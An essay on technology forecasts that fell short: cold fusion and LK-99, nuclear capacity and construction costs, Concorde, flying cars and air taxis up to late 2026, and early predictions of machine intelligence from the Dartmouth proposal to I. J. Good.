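In seven of the nine Utah cells, the excess heat was no larger than the full correction for escaping gas. This shows how much the result depended on the assumption that the gas escaped without recombining. It doesn't prove that recombination caused the excess, since full recombination was unlikely. Closed cells avoid the problem by recombining all the gas, and most experimenters who used them found no excess heat.

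Calibration was another weakness. Researchers switched on a small heater of known power, measured how far the temperature rose, and used the resulting watts per degree to convert the cell's whole temperature difference into watts. But a hot cell loses heat disproportionately fast, so the figure measured at its running temperature is too high for lower temperatures, and the method tends to overestimate the heat. The Energy Research Advisory Board concluded that a calibration error of a few percent would invalidate nearly all the positive reports. The typical excess corresponded to about half a degree, or some 20 millionths of a volt from the temperature sensor.

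The panel could not explain the bursts of heat that a few groups had described, which raised a cell's temperature by tens of degrees, too large a rise to be a calibration error. It had no written account of these bursts to examine, and called them "mysterious and perplexing". In one case a cell reportedly gave off 35 watts for 90 minutes, but measurements afterwards found no extra tritium, so deuterium fusion was not the cause.

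The neutron evidence failed more clearly. When water captures a neutron, it emits a gamma ray of about 2.22 MeV, and Fleischmann and Pons published a peak they attributed to these rays. A group at MIT showed that the peak was narrower than the type of detector they used could produce and that the energy scale was inconsistent. The group then put a known neutron source in water and recorded the real peak alongside others from natural background radiation, which can be used to check the energy scale. The panel concluded that the Utah peak was an artefact of the apparatus. Fleischmann and Pons also withdrew their early claim to have found helium.

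Tritium was the last serious evidence for cold fusion. *Production of tritium from D2O electrolysis at a palladium cathode* (Packham, Wolf and colleagues, 1989) reported it in eleven cells at Texas A&M. Electrolysis concentrates the traces of tritium already in heavy water, but some of these cells contained too much for that to explain. However, similar cells produced at most one neutron for every ten billion tritium atoms. Wolf concluded in 1990 that the palladium had been contaminated.

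### What later work added

*Reading the ERAB report again*, a later commentary, objects that an official panel should have waited at least five years. The field did get that time, because Utah, Japan and Toyota all paid for further research in the 1990s, but none got a working device. In the Department of Energy's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004), reviewers divided about evenly on whether some cells had produced excess power. But most, including some who accepted the excess power, noted that nobody could repeat the effect reliably and that it had not grown in over a decade. Their conclusions were similar to those of 1989. The lack of growth was probably the worst sign, because researchers normally learn to enlarge a real effect as they come to understand it.

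Google later spent about $10 million on a new search, according to *Google funds cold fusion research results still negative*. Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*, found no evidence of the effect. They still considered the question open, because some earlier positive results had required palladium containing unusually large amounts of deuterium. Berlinguette told Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?* that such conditions are hard to hold steady long enough for reliable measurements. That is a reason to run another experiment, but it also shows how a claim can remain open however many replications fail.

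In 2025 Berlinguette's group reported fusion in palladium, but by a different process from the one claimed in 1989. Chemistry World describes a bench-top accelerator that fires deuterium ions into a palladium target while an electrochemical cell feeds more deuterium into the metal. The ions fuse because they arrive at high speed, a process physicists have understood for decades. The extra deuterium gives the ions more to hit, and it raised the fusion rate by 15 percent, with an uncertainty of 2 percentage points, according to *Electrochemically-enhanced nuclear fusion of deuterium*. Nature Asia (2025) puts the output at about a billionth of a watt for 15 watts of input.

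Berkeley Lab (2026) is offering to license a related method, in which particles from a radioactive source trigger fusion in metal loaded with deuterium. The offer mentions both heat and radiation, but compares the device with existing radioactive sources, not power stations. Real deuterium fusion on a bench is useful to physicists, but it does not confirm the 1989 claim about heat.

### LK-99

In July 2023 a South Korean team led by Lee Sukbae and Kim Ji-Hoon posted papers claiming that LK-99, a lead compound containing some copper, was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure. A superconductor carries current without resistance, and engineers would have many uses for one that needed no cooling. Other laboratories could bake the material from common ingredients, and dozens of people tried, some posting their progress online.

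Experiments refuted the claim in less than four weeks. The sudden drop in resistance that the team had observed came from an impurity, copper sulphide, which changes its structure at about the same temperature. Ordinary magnetism made the samples half float above a magnet. Researchers in Germany then grew pure crystals and found that they were insulators.

Traders on the prediction markets Manifold and Polymarket bid up the chance of a successful replication at the start of August, when videos of half-floating samples and a favourable theoretical calculation appeared, but had largely given up on it by the middle of the month. In hindsight they were too optimistic for a few days, but they had some reason to take LK-99 seriously. No accepted theory rules out superconductivity at room temperature, and another material had already superconducted at about −23 °C under enormous pressure. Cold fusion,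 by contrast, conflicted with half a century of nuclear measurements.

### Why the skeptics won so quickly

Fleischmann and Pons claimed that fusion was already happening in a jar, and anyone with palladium and heavy water could test the claim. American laboratories spent several tens of millions of dollars in all, but each test was cheap enough for many groups to try at once. Researchers also knew from nuclear theory which particles to look for and how many to expect. The skeptics relied on this precise theory, which had a long record of success, so they didn't need a general rule that new technologies disappoint.

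Most technology forecasts cannot be tested this way. When David Rose suggested in 1968 that fusion might reach the grid within 35 years, no experiment that year could have proved him wrong, because the answer depended on machines and funding that did not yet exist. Skeptics also have to wait to find out whether they are right. It took 27 years and billions of dollars to show that Stephen Bodner was wrong about the National Ignition Facility.

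## Nuclear power and supersonic airliners, which arrived without the change foretold

Nuclear power stations and supersonic airliners both worked. Reactors began supplying national grids roughly on time, and Concorde carried paying passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976. But governments and experts were wrong about how much change these machines would bring. Unlike the cold fusion claim, their predictions depended on costs, demand and what the public would tolerate.

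### "Too cheap to meter"

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also predicted much longer lives, fast and safe travel under the sea, and an end to great regional famines.

Strauss did not name the source of this electricity, and defenders of the nuclear industry have argued that he meant fusion, then a secret programme. In *Too Cheap to Meter*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history of the phrase, the historian Thomas Wellock found no sign of fusion in Strauss's papers on the speech, which was about fission. A few days after the speech, reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors. He repeated the prediction, said the day might be "close at hand", and hoped to live to see it. When he did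 discuss fusion publicly, in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect.

The remark is a poor example of what experts believed. Strauss told his audience that he was speaking for himself, and the electricity industry objected at once. The president of one utility called the idea "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. IEER's *Insurmountable Risks* (2006), a book critical of nuclear power, claims that every serious analysis of the time predicted that nuclear electricity would be expensive. Strauss himself opposed a huge government programme of reactor building in 1956 and said the United States was not in a "kilowatt race" with the Soviet Union, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Development of Atom Power*.

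The utility president had identified the weak point in the argument. Even free fuel would not have made electricity free, because someone still has to pay for the reactor, the power lines and the staff. William Laurence of the New York Times, who heard the speech, wrote that nuclear fuel would soon be so cheap that only hydroelectric power could compete. He was roughly right about the fuel.

### The capacity forecasts

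Official forecasts of nuclear capacity were much more specific and are better evidence of what governments expected. Capacity is the most power a country's stations can deliver at one time. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts, is about the capacity of one large reactor.

Muehlhauser lists a 1967 forecast that "installed power" in the European Economic Community would grow from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. This almost certainly refers to nuclear plants, though the quotation does not mention them, because the six member countries already had many times 3,700 megawatts of ordinary power stations. The Community's own programme also envisaged about 40,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980, according to Communauté européenne's *Neuf milliards de kilowatts-heure déjà produits* (1966).

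The world forecasts were bolder. In *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, an article for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Goodman and Krymm gave 3,600 GW as the most likely capacity in 2000. They also collected American forecasts for 1980, which show how quickly official opinion could change.

| Forecast made in | Place and year | Forecast (GW) | Approximate outcome (GW) |
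|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | United States, 1980 | 40 | 50 |
| 1970 | United States, 1980 | 150 | 50 |
| 1974 | United States, 1980 | 102 | 50 |
| 1974 | United States, 2000 | 850–1,400 | 100 |
| 1967 | European Community (six members), 2000 | 370 | 90 |
| 1978 | United Kingdom, 2000 | 40 at most | 12 |
| 1975 | World, 2000 | 3,600 | 350 |

The 1962 forecast of American nuclear capacity in 1980 was closer than the 1974 forecast, although it was made 18 years ahead instead of six. Between those years, utilities ordered many reactors, and officials kept raising their estimates to match. Resources' *Atomic Power Plants* noted in 1967 that the top of each range tended to become the bottom of the next. The British figure in the table comes from Hansard (1978), the record of parliamentary debates. It was a ceiling, so it was not strictly wrong.

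Goodman and Krymm expected nuclear growth to slow. World capacity had grown about 29 percent a year, from 7 GW in 1965 to 92 GW in 1975, and their forecast for 2000 required only about 16 percent a year. They warned about financing, licensing and public acceptance, and gave ranges as well as single figures. But the ranges were far too narrow. The lowest world forecast they reported for 2000 was 2,450 GW, seven times the actual capacity that year.

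Most forecasters also expected electricity demand to keep growing fast. Goodman and Krymm describe a firm belief, before the 1973 oil crisis, that it would grow by 7 to 8 percent a year in industrial countries for the rest of the century. Demand grows more than fivefold in 25 years at 7 percent a year, but only doubles at 3 percent.

The error in the world forecast can be split into two parts. Goodman and Krymm expected nuclear plants to make up about 40 percent of the world's electric capacity, which implies a total of 9,000 GW. The world actually had about 3,400 GW of power stations of all kinds in 2000, and about a tenth of that was nuclear:

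- Total capacity: 9,000 ÷ 3,400 ≈ 2.6 times too high
- Nuclear share: 40% ÷ 10% ≈ 4 times too high
- Both together: 2.6 × 4 ≈ 10 times too high

Slow demand therefore explains a large part of the error, but the lower nuclear share explains more. The two are connected, because a utility with too many power stations will cancel the most expensive ones first.

The French government kept building reactors, but demand for electricity grew less than expected. A 1973 forecast put French consumption in 2000 at 750 terawatt-hours, and it was actually about 430. According to Global Chance, the state utility EDF did not abandon a single reactor order, and France ended up with more nuclear capacity than it needed.

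### Why reactors became expensive

Nuclear plants are expensive to build but cheap to fuel. After the oil price quadrupled, Goodman and Krymm calculated that a nuclear plant would save about $70 a year in fuel per kilowatt of capacity compared with an oil-fired plant. They concluded that three or four years of savings would cover the largest difference in construction cost that anyone expected, which implies a difference of at most $280 per kilowatt.

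American construction costs soon made this estimate look far too optimistic. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) compares two official cost models for the same kind of 1,144-megawatt reactor entering service in 1987. The reactor cost $1.46 billion before interest and took 72 months in the model based on the better projects, compared with $2.53 billion and 98 months in the one based on typical projects. The gap is about $940 per kilowatt, or roughly $400 in 1974 prices, which is more than the whole expected difference between a nuclear plant and an oil plant.

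Researchers agree that costs rose in most countries but disagree about why. An older analysis that Forsyth and colleagues cite attributes 72 percent of the American increase from 1976 to 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Much of this work involved regulatory reviews, inspection, testing and paperwork. Regulators also ordered design changes during construction, so crews had to redo finished work. This is good evidence that regulation raised costs, though it doesn't show how much of the regulation was unnecessary.

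Site labour was another problem. Productivity fell faster on nuclear sites than in American construction generally, and by 1987 labour made up about two thirds of a typical plant's cost. Other problems caused some of the low productivity, because workers get little done while waiting for a late component or a corrected drawing. Forsyth and colleagues built a model to separate the causes, and attributed 48 percent of the gap between the two plants to rework, 30 percent to low productivity, 18 percent to extra interest and 4 percent to late supplies.

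Their model also assigns 36 percent of the rework to the regulator and 43 percent to the design and management team. These figures are much less informative than they look, because the researchers set the competence of the designers and builders as an input and assumed that the regulator was responsible for incomplete designs. Someone who thinks utilities started building too early could shift much of the blame from the regulator to the managers.

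A different explanation is that companies enlarged reactors too quickly. According to the American Physical Society, the biggest American nuclear plant before 1963 had a capacity of 300 megawatts, and the average was over 1,000 by 1970. Engineers designed new reactors before anyone had learned much from operating the previous ones. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021) reports that costs rose with experience in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, India and Japan, and argues that large nuclear plants are inherently hard to build in volume.

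South Korea is the main exception and a problem for that argument, because its costs fell as it built more large reactors of similar design. Its single state-owned utility probably helped, but France also had one and built long series of standard reactors. French plants still became significantly more expensive per kilowatt over 20 years, according to *Can nuclear energy contribute to the energy transition?* (2024). Standard designs and a single buyer may be necessary for costs to fall, but they were not enough in France.

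American builders also learned from experience. One study reviewed by Forsyth and colleagues found that an engineering firm's costs fell by 7 percent each time it doubled the number of plants it had built. Experienced firms built more cheaply than inexperienced ones even while the industry's costs were rising. The rising costs therefore seem more likely to have come from changes in rules and designs that affected every firm than from an inability to learn.

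*Forgone benefits of disruption to nuclear power since late-1960’s* (2017) gives the most optimistic account. It reports that costs fell until 1967 and then rose in seven countries, and calculates that nuclear power might now cost a tenth as much if the early trend had continued. The early period is too short to support that calculation. The early plants were small, and manufacturers sold some of the cheap reactors of the mid-1960s at a loss to win customers. It is reasonable to think that better policy would have made reactors cheaper, but not to estimate by how much from those years.

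Nuclear construction costs still differ greatly between countries. *Flexible nuclear power and fluctuating renewables?* (2023) cites 2018 estimates from MIT of $5,500 per kilowatt in the United States, $6,800 in France and $2,800 in China. The physics is the same in all three, so the high Western costs must come mostly from how and where people build.

### The supersonic fleet

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner, and the United States chose Boeing at the end of 1966 to build a larger and faster competitor, the 2707. American officials expected airlines to buy about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Passenger jets had replaced propeller airliners on long routes within a few years, so it seemed natural that faster jets would replace slower ones.

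An aircraft flying faster than sound produces a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. The boom follows the aircraft along its whole route, not only when it passes the speed of sound. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested the public's reaction by having military jets fly over Oklahoma City for six months, causing up to eight booms a day. At the end, about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms.

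Both sides could cite that result. Most people said they could put up with the booms, but an airline network would have exposed many cities, and a quarter of their residents would have been a great many angry people. Congress stopped funding the Boeing 2707 in 1971, before Boeing finished a prototype. In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land, which left Concorde with mostly ocean routes.

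Airlines had taken out more than 70 options on Concorde, which did not oblige them to buy, and only 14 aircraft entered airline service, seven with British Airways and seven with Air France, both state-owned at the time. Pan Am and TWA, the most important foreign customers, gave up their options in January 1973, nine months before the start of the oil crisis that people often blame. High fuel prices then made Concorde's position worse.

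### Fuel for one seat across the Atlantic

A rough calculation shows why they had doubts. Concorde burned about 20 tonnes of fuel an hour and crossed from London to New York in about three and a half hours, with 100 seats. A Boeing 747 burned about 11 tonnes an hour, took about seven hours, and had room for around 400 people:

- Concorde: 20 × 3.5 ÷ 100 = 0.70 tonnes per seat
- Boeing 747: 11 × 7 ÷ 400 ≈ 0.19 tonnes per seat

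The two aircraft used similar amounts of fuel for the crossing, but the 747 carried four times as many people. Concorde therefore used half a tonne more fuel per seat, or about 165 US gallons. This added $20 to the cost of a seat in the early 1970s, when fuel was roughly 12 cents a gallon, and $165 in 1981, when it was roughly a dollar. The difference per passenger also depended on how full each aircraft was.

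Some travellers were willing to pay that to save three and a half hours, but too few to support hundreds of aircraft, especially when an airline also had to recover the cost of buying and maintaining a small, complicated fleet. Concorde became a luxury service with fares above ordinary first class. A crash near Paris in 2000 killed 113 people and grounded the fleet for over a year. Both airlines retired the aircraft in 2003, citing weak demand and rising maintenance costs.

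### New reactors and quieter booms

Interest in both technologies has revived. ANS's *IAEA again raises global nuclear power projections* reports that the IAEA expects world nuclear capacity to grow from 377 GW at the end of 2024 to between 561 and 992 GW by 2050. Even the higher figure is less than a third of what Goodman and Krymm thought most likely for 2000. Roughly 70 reactors are under construction, mostly outside the West, according to *The Nuclear Energy Race*.

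To meet the industry's own target, the capacity connected each year would have to rise from 14.4 GW in the late 2020s to 65.3 GW in the late 2040s, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report*. Planners often assume that costs will fall with experience. *Can They Compete?* (2024) found assumed reductions of 2 to 15 percent for each doubling of production, although costs have sometimes risen.

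Data centres have given the industry a new kind of customer, which may solve the problem of weak demand but not that of high costs. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, that its owner plans to restart, and Google agreed to buy power from small reactors that Kairos Power plans to build by 2035. Restarting an old reactor avoids most of the construction risk, so it is weak evidence of whether new ones will be affordable. The Google agreement is a better test, but those reactors have not been built yet.

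The United States is also reconsidering supersonic flight over land. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the 1973 ban and set noise limits for supersonic aircraft. NASA's X-59, which first flew in October 2025, has a long, thin shape meant to reduce the sonic boom to a quiet thump. NASA intends to fly it over American towns and ask residents what they heard, much as the FAA did in Oklahoma City.

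The American company Boom flew its small test aircraft, the XB-1, faster than sound in January 2025 and is developing an airliner called Overture for 60 to 80 passengers. It has collected orders and options from several airlines, as Concorde's makers did. Permission to fly supersonic over land would open many routes that Concorde never had, and modern engines and materials should help. But supersonic flight would still need extra fuel, and airlines would still have to find enough passengers willing to pay for speed.

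### Would not work, or would not pay

People who said in the 1950s that reactors could not supply a grid were proved wrong within a few years, and those who doubted in 1962 that an airliner could cruise at twice the speed of sound were also wrong. Doubts that these machines would make money were much better founded, but whether they were right depends on who was paying. British Airways eventually made an operating profit on Concorde because the British and French governments had paid to develop it and never recovered the money.

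The forecast "It will not pay" was too sweeping for nuclear power. Reactors supplied 16 percent of the world's electricity in 1999, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *The future is changing*, and Korean utilities built them at falling cost. The best skeptical forecasts were narrower. The utility president who dismissed Strauss in the 1950s said that cheap fuel would not make electricity free, and he could show why from an ordinary customer's bill. He did not deny that reactors would work or find buyers.

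## Flying cars

Engineers have been building cars that fly since the 1930s. Some of these cars flew well, but like Concorde they found few customers. "Where's my flying car?" has become the standard complaint about technologies that people expected and never got, although the predictions behind it were much vaguer than the forecasts for nuclear power.

Writers often quote Henry Ford as saying in 1940 that people might smile, but a combination of aeroplane and motor car was coming. The quotation includes no date and no number of vehicles, so it is unclear whether Ford meant a single working machine or something that ordinary families would own. A working machine already existed in 1940. Waldo Waterman's Arrowbile, which had a Studebaker car engine, first flew in February 1937. Flying cars for ordinary families have still not arrived.

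### Cars with wings

After the Second World War, American aircraft makers needed civilian customers. In July 1946 Convair flew the Model 116, a two-seat car with detachable wings and tail and a separate engine for the propeller. It made 66 test flights. The larger Model 118 followed in November 1947, but one prototype ran out of fuel and crashed, and Convair soon gave up the project.

Moulton Taylor got further with the Aerocar, which first flew in 1949. One person could convert it from car to aircraft in five minutes, and the American aviation authorities approved it for mass production in 1956. Ling-Temco-Vought agreed to manufacture it if Taylor could find 500 buyers, but he found only about half that many. He built about six. An Aerocar cost $12,000 in 1951, roughly $7,000 more than the cheapest light aircraft, so a customer could have bought a plane and a new car for less.

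Flying cars were expensive, and their design was a compromise between a car and an aircraft. A road vehicle has to survive bumps and collisions, which makes it heavy, but an aircraft has to be light. Most flying cars also needed a runway, so the owner still had to drive to an airfield.

In the late 1960s, Paul Moller began developing vehicles that would take off vertically and so need no runway. His best-known design, the Skycar M400, had four pairs of rotary engines. None of his vehicles flew freely above the cushion of air that forms close to the ground, and his company has been dormant since 2015.

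A few firms still work on the original idea. Klein Vision's AirCar flew between two airports in Slovakia in 2021 and was certified as an aircraft the next year. Another Slovak company, AeroMobil, planned to announce "the first flying roadster" in 2017 but never put one on sale.

### From flying car to air taxi

Most companies that promise flying cars today mean small electric aircraft that take off and land vertically, now usually called eVTOLs, which would not drive on roads. Uber's *Fast-Forwarding to a Future of On-Demand Urban Air Transportation* (2016) proposed a network of these aircraft in which passengers would buy a seat instead of owning the vehicle. Professional pilots would fly them at first, and computers would take over later. A trip from San Francisco to San Jose would take 15 minutes instead of nearly two hours.

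"Fast-Forwarding to a Future of On-Demand Urban Air Transportation", published by Uber in October 2016, described an air-taxi service as "achievable in the coming decade" if regulators, designers and cities all worked together. Uber's later announcements set the 2023 date often linked to the plan. No service had started by the end of 2023 or by October 2026, ten years after the paper. Uber had already sold its air-taxi division to Joby Aviation, a Californian aircraft developer, in 2020.

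An air taxi is a much more modest idea than a flying family car, and closer to a helicopter service with quieter, cheaper aircraft. If Joby or a competitor succeeds, Uber's forecast will have come true a few years late, but Ford's, as it is usually read, will still be wrong.

### The power needed to hover

A rotor holds an aircraft up by pushing air down. It can push a lot of air slowly or a little air quickly, and the first takes less power. In the ideal case, air passes through the rotor at speed v and reaches 2v below it. The upward force is then 2ρAv², where ρ is the density of air and A is the total area the rotors sweep. In a hover this force equals the weight, W. Power is the force multiplied by v, which gives

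P = W^1.5 ÷ √(2ρA)

For a two-tonne aircraft with ten square metres of rotor at sea level:

- Weight: 2,000 × 9.81 = 19,620 newtons
- W^1.5 ≈ 2.75 million
- √(2 × 1.225 × 10) ≈ 4.95
- Ideal power ≈ 555 kilowatts, or about 745 horsepower

Real rotors and motors waste some of the power. At 70 percent efficiency, the battery has to supply about 790 kilowatts. Larger rotors reduce the power needed, but quadrupling their area only halves it.

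Uber assumed a four-person aircraft would carry a 140-kilowatt-hour battery with cells that store 400 watt-hours per kilogram. The cells would weigh 350 kilograms, and a light casing would add 30 percent, for a total of about 455 kilograms. With cells that store 250 watt-hours per kilogram, roughly what good ones stored in 2016, the battery and casing would weigh about 730 kilograms, more than a third of the aircraft's weight. Uber also wanted to keep the last 20 percent of the charge in reserve.

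| Rotor area | Power drawn | Hover on full battery | Hover with 20% in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m² | 790 kW | 11 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 30 m² | 460 kW | 18 minutes | 15 minutes |

Wings make longer trips possible. Uber optimistically assumed that they would produce 17 times as much lift as drag at 150 miles per hour, in which case the same aircraft would need only about 84 kilowatts to cruise. It would use 28 kilowatt-hours to cruise for 20 minutes and cover 50 miles, and about 26 to hover for just two minutes with the smaller rotors. This is why Joby's aircraft has wings, and why its rotors tilt forward after take-off.

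The Chinese company EHang chose a simpler design without wings. Its EH216-S weighs at most 620 kilograms with two people on board and can fly for up to 25 minutes and up to 30 kilometres, according to Soha's *Taxi bay Trung Quốc sắp thử ở Hà Nội*.

### Storrs Hall's argument

J. Storrs Hall, an American nanotechnology researcher, argues in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018) that engineers could have given us private flight decades ago and that bad policy stopped them. In his account, certifying a new design became so slow and expensive that manufacturers kept selling old ones. Lawsuits over accidents then raised the price of small aircraft until few people could afford them.

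Hall also blames a stagnant energy supply. American energy use per person had grown for generations but levelled off in the 1970s, and he attributes this partly to hostility to nuclear power. He found that old predictions of technologies that needed much more energy, such as flying cars, mostly failed, while predictions of those that needed little, such as better communications, came true much more often.

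Sales of small aircraft partly support Hall. According to Uber, sales were about 20,000 a year in the 1970s and have been only a few thousand a year since the early 1980s, which fits the rise in liability costs. But production also fell sharply decades before the wave of lawsuits, soon after manufacturers built about 48,000 small aircraft in 1946, when many military pilots had just come home. Congress limited liability for older aircraft in 1994, but sales were still only a few thousand a year in 2016. Hall's supporters can reply that certification was still expensive, so the law removed only part of the burden.

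Helicopters are a better test. They need no runway, and regulators already allow them over cities. Hundreds of helicopters flew in São Paulo each day when Uber wrote its paper, yet manufacturers worldwide made only about 1,000 civil helicopters a year. The most popular model, the Robinson R44, cost $473,000. Regulation probably adds to that price, but it doesn't explain why helicopters are loud and hard to fly.

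The energy argument is weaker, at least for air taxis. In Uber's cost model, electricity accounts for about 12 percent of direct operating costs, compared with 36 percent for pilots and 22 percent for maintenance, so even free electricity would not make flights much cheaper. The weight of batteries does limit these aircraft, but generating more electricity would not solve that problem.

### Noise, skill, space and cost

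Uber estimated that the R44, one of the smaller helicopters, produces about 87 decibels on the ground when it passes 250 feet overhead. Uber wanted the aircraft in a fleet of hundreds to produce 67 decibels, a hundredth of the sound energy. Replacing one large rotor with many small, slower ones could cut rotor noise to roughly a tenth, and electric motors are much quieter than engines. The target may be achievable, but nobody has tested how a city would react to hundreds of these aircraft a day. Residents of Oklahoma City did not get used to sonic booms as readily as they would have needed to for supersonic airliners to be accepted.

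Flying is also more dangerous than driving. Small commercial flights in the United States killed about 1.2 people per 100 million passenger miles, twice the rate for cars, even though professionals flew them. Many of the crashes happened in Alaska, where pilots often lacked good weather information, so the same aircraft might be safer over a city. Private pilots have less training and a worse safety record. A commercial pilot needs at least 500 hours of experience, and few car owners would spend that long learning. Automation could solve this problem, but when Uber wrote, regulators had certified computerised flight controls only for large commercial aircraft, which gives Hall's argument some support.

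Uber called the shortage of landing sites the greatest operational barrier to air taxis in cities. Its model had 83 large sites for 1,000 aircraft across three or four cities, so most passengers would still need a car at each end of the flight. Uber conceded that air taxis were unlikely to be a good early choice for the typical urban commute of 8.5 miles. They would mainly suit people who travel much further.

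Uber's plan projected a fare of $21 for a shared 45-mile flight. That fare depended on self-flying aircraft that cost $200,000 each and were built at a rate of about 5,000 a year, nearly five times the world's output of civil helicopters. Uber expected the first aircraft to cost $1.2 million each and carry a pilot. Lower fares would bring more passengers and larger production runs, but an operator would first have to attract enough passengers at the higher fares.

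Hall is probably right that liability and slow certification damaged the small-aircraft industry and delayed improvements that would have made flying safer. These problems are much less likely to be the main reason families don't own flying cars. Looser rules in the 1970s might have produced more and better private planes, but their owners would still have needed a pilot's skills and somewhere to land.

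### Air taxis in late 2026

No company has brought an air taxi into regular public service on the date it promised.

| Company | Promised start of passenger service | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | 2023 | Left the business in 2020 |
| Volocopter (Germany) | Paris Olympics, 2024 | No paid service; insolvent in December 2024, then sold |
| Lilium (Germany) | 2025 | Insolvent in October 2024; a rescue failed in 2025 |
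| EHang (China) | March 2026 | Certified, but public ticket sales delayed |
| Joby (United States) | End of 2026 | Not certified; now aims for 2027 |
| Archer (United States) | Before 2027 | Not certified; now aims for 2027 |

Volocopter and Lilium ran out of money before they could certify their aircraft, so their failures are better evidence about the cost of certification than about whether the designs would have worked. Lilium had chosen a difficult design, with small fans that pushed air down very fast. Uber had warned in 2016 that such aircraft would need much more power to take off and would be hard to make quiet.

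Joby's latest delay came at short notice. In July, Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year’s End* reported that the company expected to carry paying passengers in 2026. By early November, it had moved its first American passenger flights to 2027, according to Ryan (2026), in *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*. Joby has announced no date for receiving its FAA certificate, and FAA pilots still have to test the aircraft. In March, Gulf News' *Joby, Archer ramp up air taxi certification, production drive* reported that Joby also aimed to start a service in Dubai in 2026.

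Asianet Newsable's *JOBY Stock Rises After Hours On Q3 Revenue Beat* mentions more than 44,000 passengers for Joby in the third quarter, but they flew with Blade, an existing air-travel business that Joby owns, not in Joby's new electric aircraft.

Archer's aircraft may now make demonstration flights from ordinary runways in Los Angeles, but the company is further behind in one important respect, because as of early November no pilot had taken the aircraft from vertical take-off into winged flight, Ryan reports. Archer hopes to do that by the end of the year. Its chief executive plans to be the first passenger, in 2027.

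EHang has come closest. It has certificates for the design, production and airworthiness of its aircraft, and its operators may carry passengers without a pilot. In March, EHang (2026) said it expected commercial flights in China to begin that month. In August, the company withdrew its revenue forecast for the year because it was still waiting for approval to sell tickets to the public. The chief executive said regulators had become more cautious after a serious accident in June, which involved a piloted light aircraft and had no direct connection with EHang (吴, 2026, *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*). In late November, *EHang Aktie*, a German article for investors, still described regular paid flights as delayed.

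This delay is better evidence for Hall's argument than most of the American history. *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026) reports that EHang had a certified aircraft and had completed more than 5,000 passenger flights in Hefei. A regulator was still holding back the service. But the service is small. EHang planned to begin with sightseeing flights at 299 yuan (about $44) a person. Soha reports that the Hefei site had four aircraft in June and planned 14 flights a day, enough for 28 passengers.

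## Predictions of machine intelligence from 1956 to 1974

Several founders of artificial intelligence estimated when machines would think as well as people. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire for the following summer. Ten researchers would spend two months on machines that could use language, form abstractions, solve problems and improve themselves. The organisers expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in that time. Their proposal introduced the term "artificial intelligence".

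Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, consider the Dartmouth workshop proposal reasonable given what people knew in 1955. The organisers had relevant experience, they divided the problem into parts, and they had no solid evidence that language would be harder for a computer than mathematics. McCarthy later said the workshop had disappointed him because "AI is harder than we thought" (Muehlhauser, 2016). Computers can now hold long conversations in ordinary language, 70 years after the workshop.

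### Four forecasts for 1967

*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) contains the clearest dated forecasts of the period. Herbert Simon gave it as a speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He and his co-author, Allen Newell, had already written programs that solved logic problems, and they made four predictions for the next ten years. The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints the predictions and much of the speech.

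| Forecast for 1967 | When it came true | What systems do in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov | Beat every human player |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1996 at the earliest, on a generous reading | Prove some theorems that mathematicians had not |
| A computer will write music that critics value highly | No agreed year | Produce whole songs from a written request |
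| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Not yet | Predict some human behaviour, but most theories are still verbal or statistical |

None of the four forecasts had clearly come true by November 1967. The chess forecast, the easiest to score, came true 30 years late. Whether the theorem forecast has come true depends on what "discover" and "important" mean. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, but a person had proposed the conjecture, and it mattered mainly to specialists. The music forecast is hard to score because Simon and Newell did not say how many critics had to approve. A competent judge had already told Simon that music composed by a computer in Illinois was aesthetically interesting.

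Simon and Newell also predicted that machines would handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind "in a visible future". This prediction is much bolder than the other four, but it has no date, so nobody can prove it wrong.

### Good's changing dates and Minsky's generation

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture at IBM, the British mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until sometime between about 1972 and 1989. He thought such a machine could design a better one, which would start an "explosion" of progress.

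Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, predicted an intelligence explosion in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He based the cost on his estimate that the human cortex has about 10 billion neurons with perhaps a hundred connecting branches each. He called the date a guess and admitted that machines might prove "merely fantastically useful" for finding information. In that case, he expected them to translate languages and write music and poetry quickly but mostly without much inspiration, which describes the chatbots of the early 2020s fairly well.

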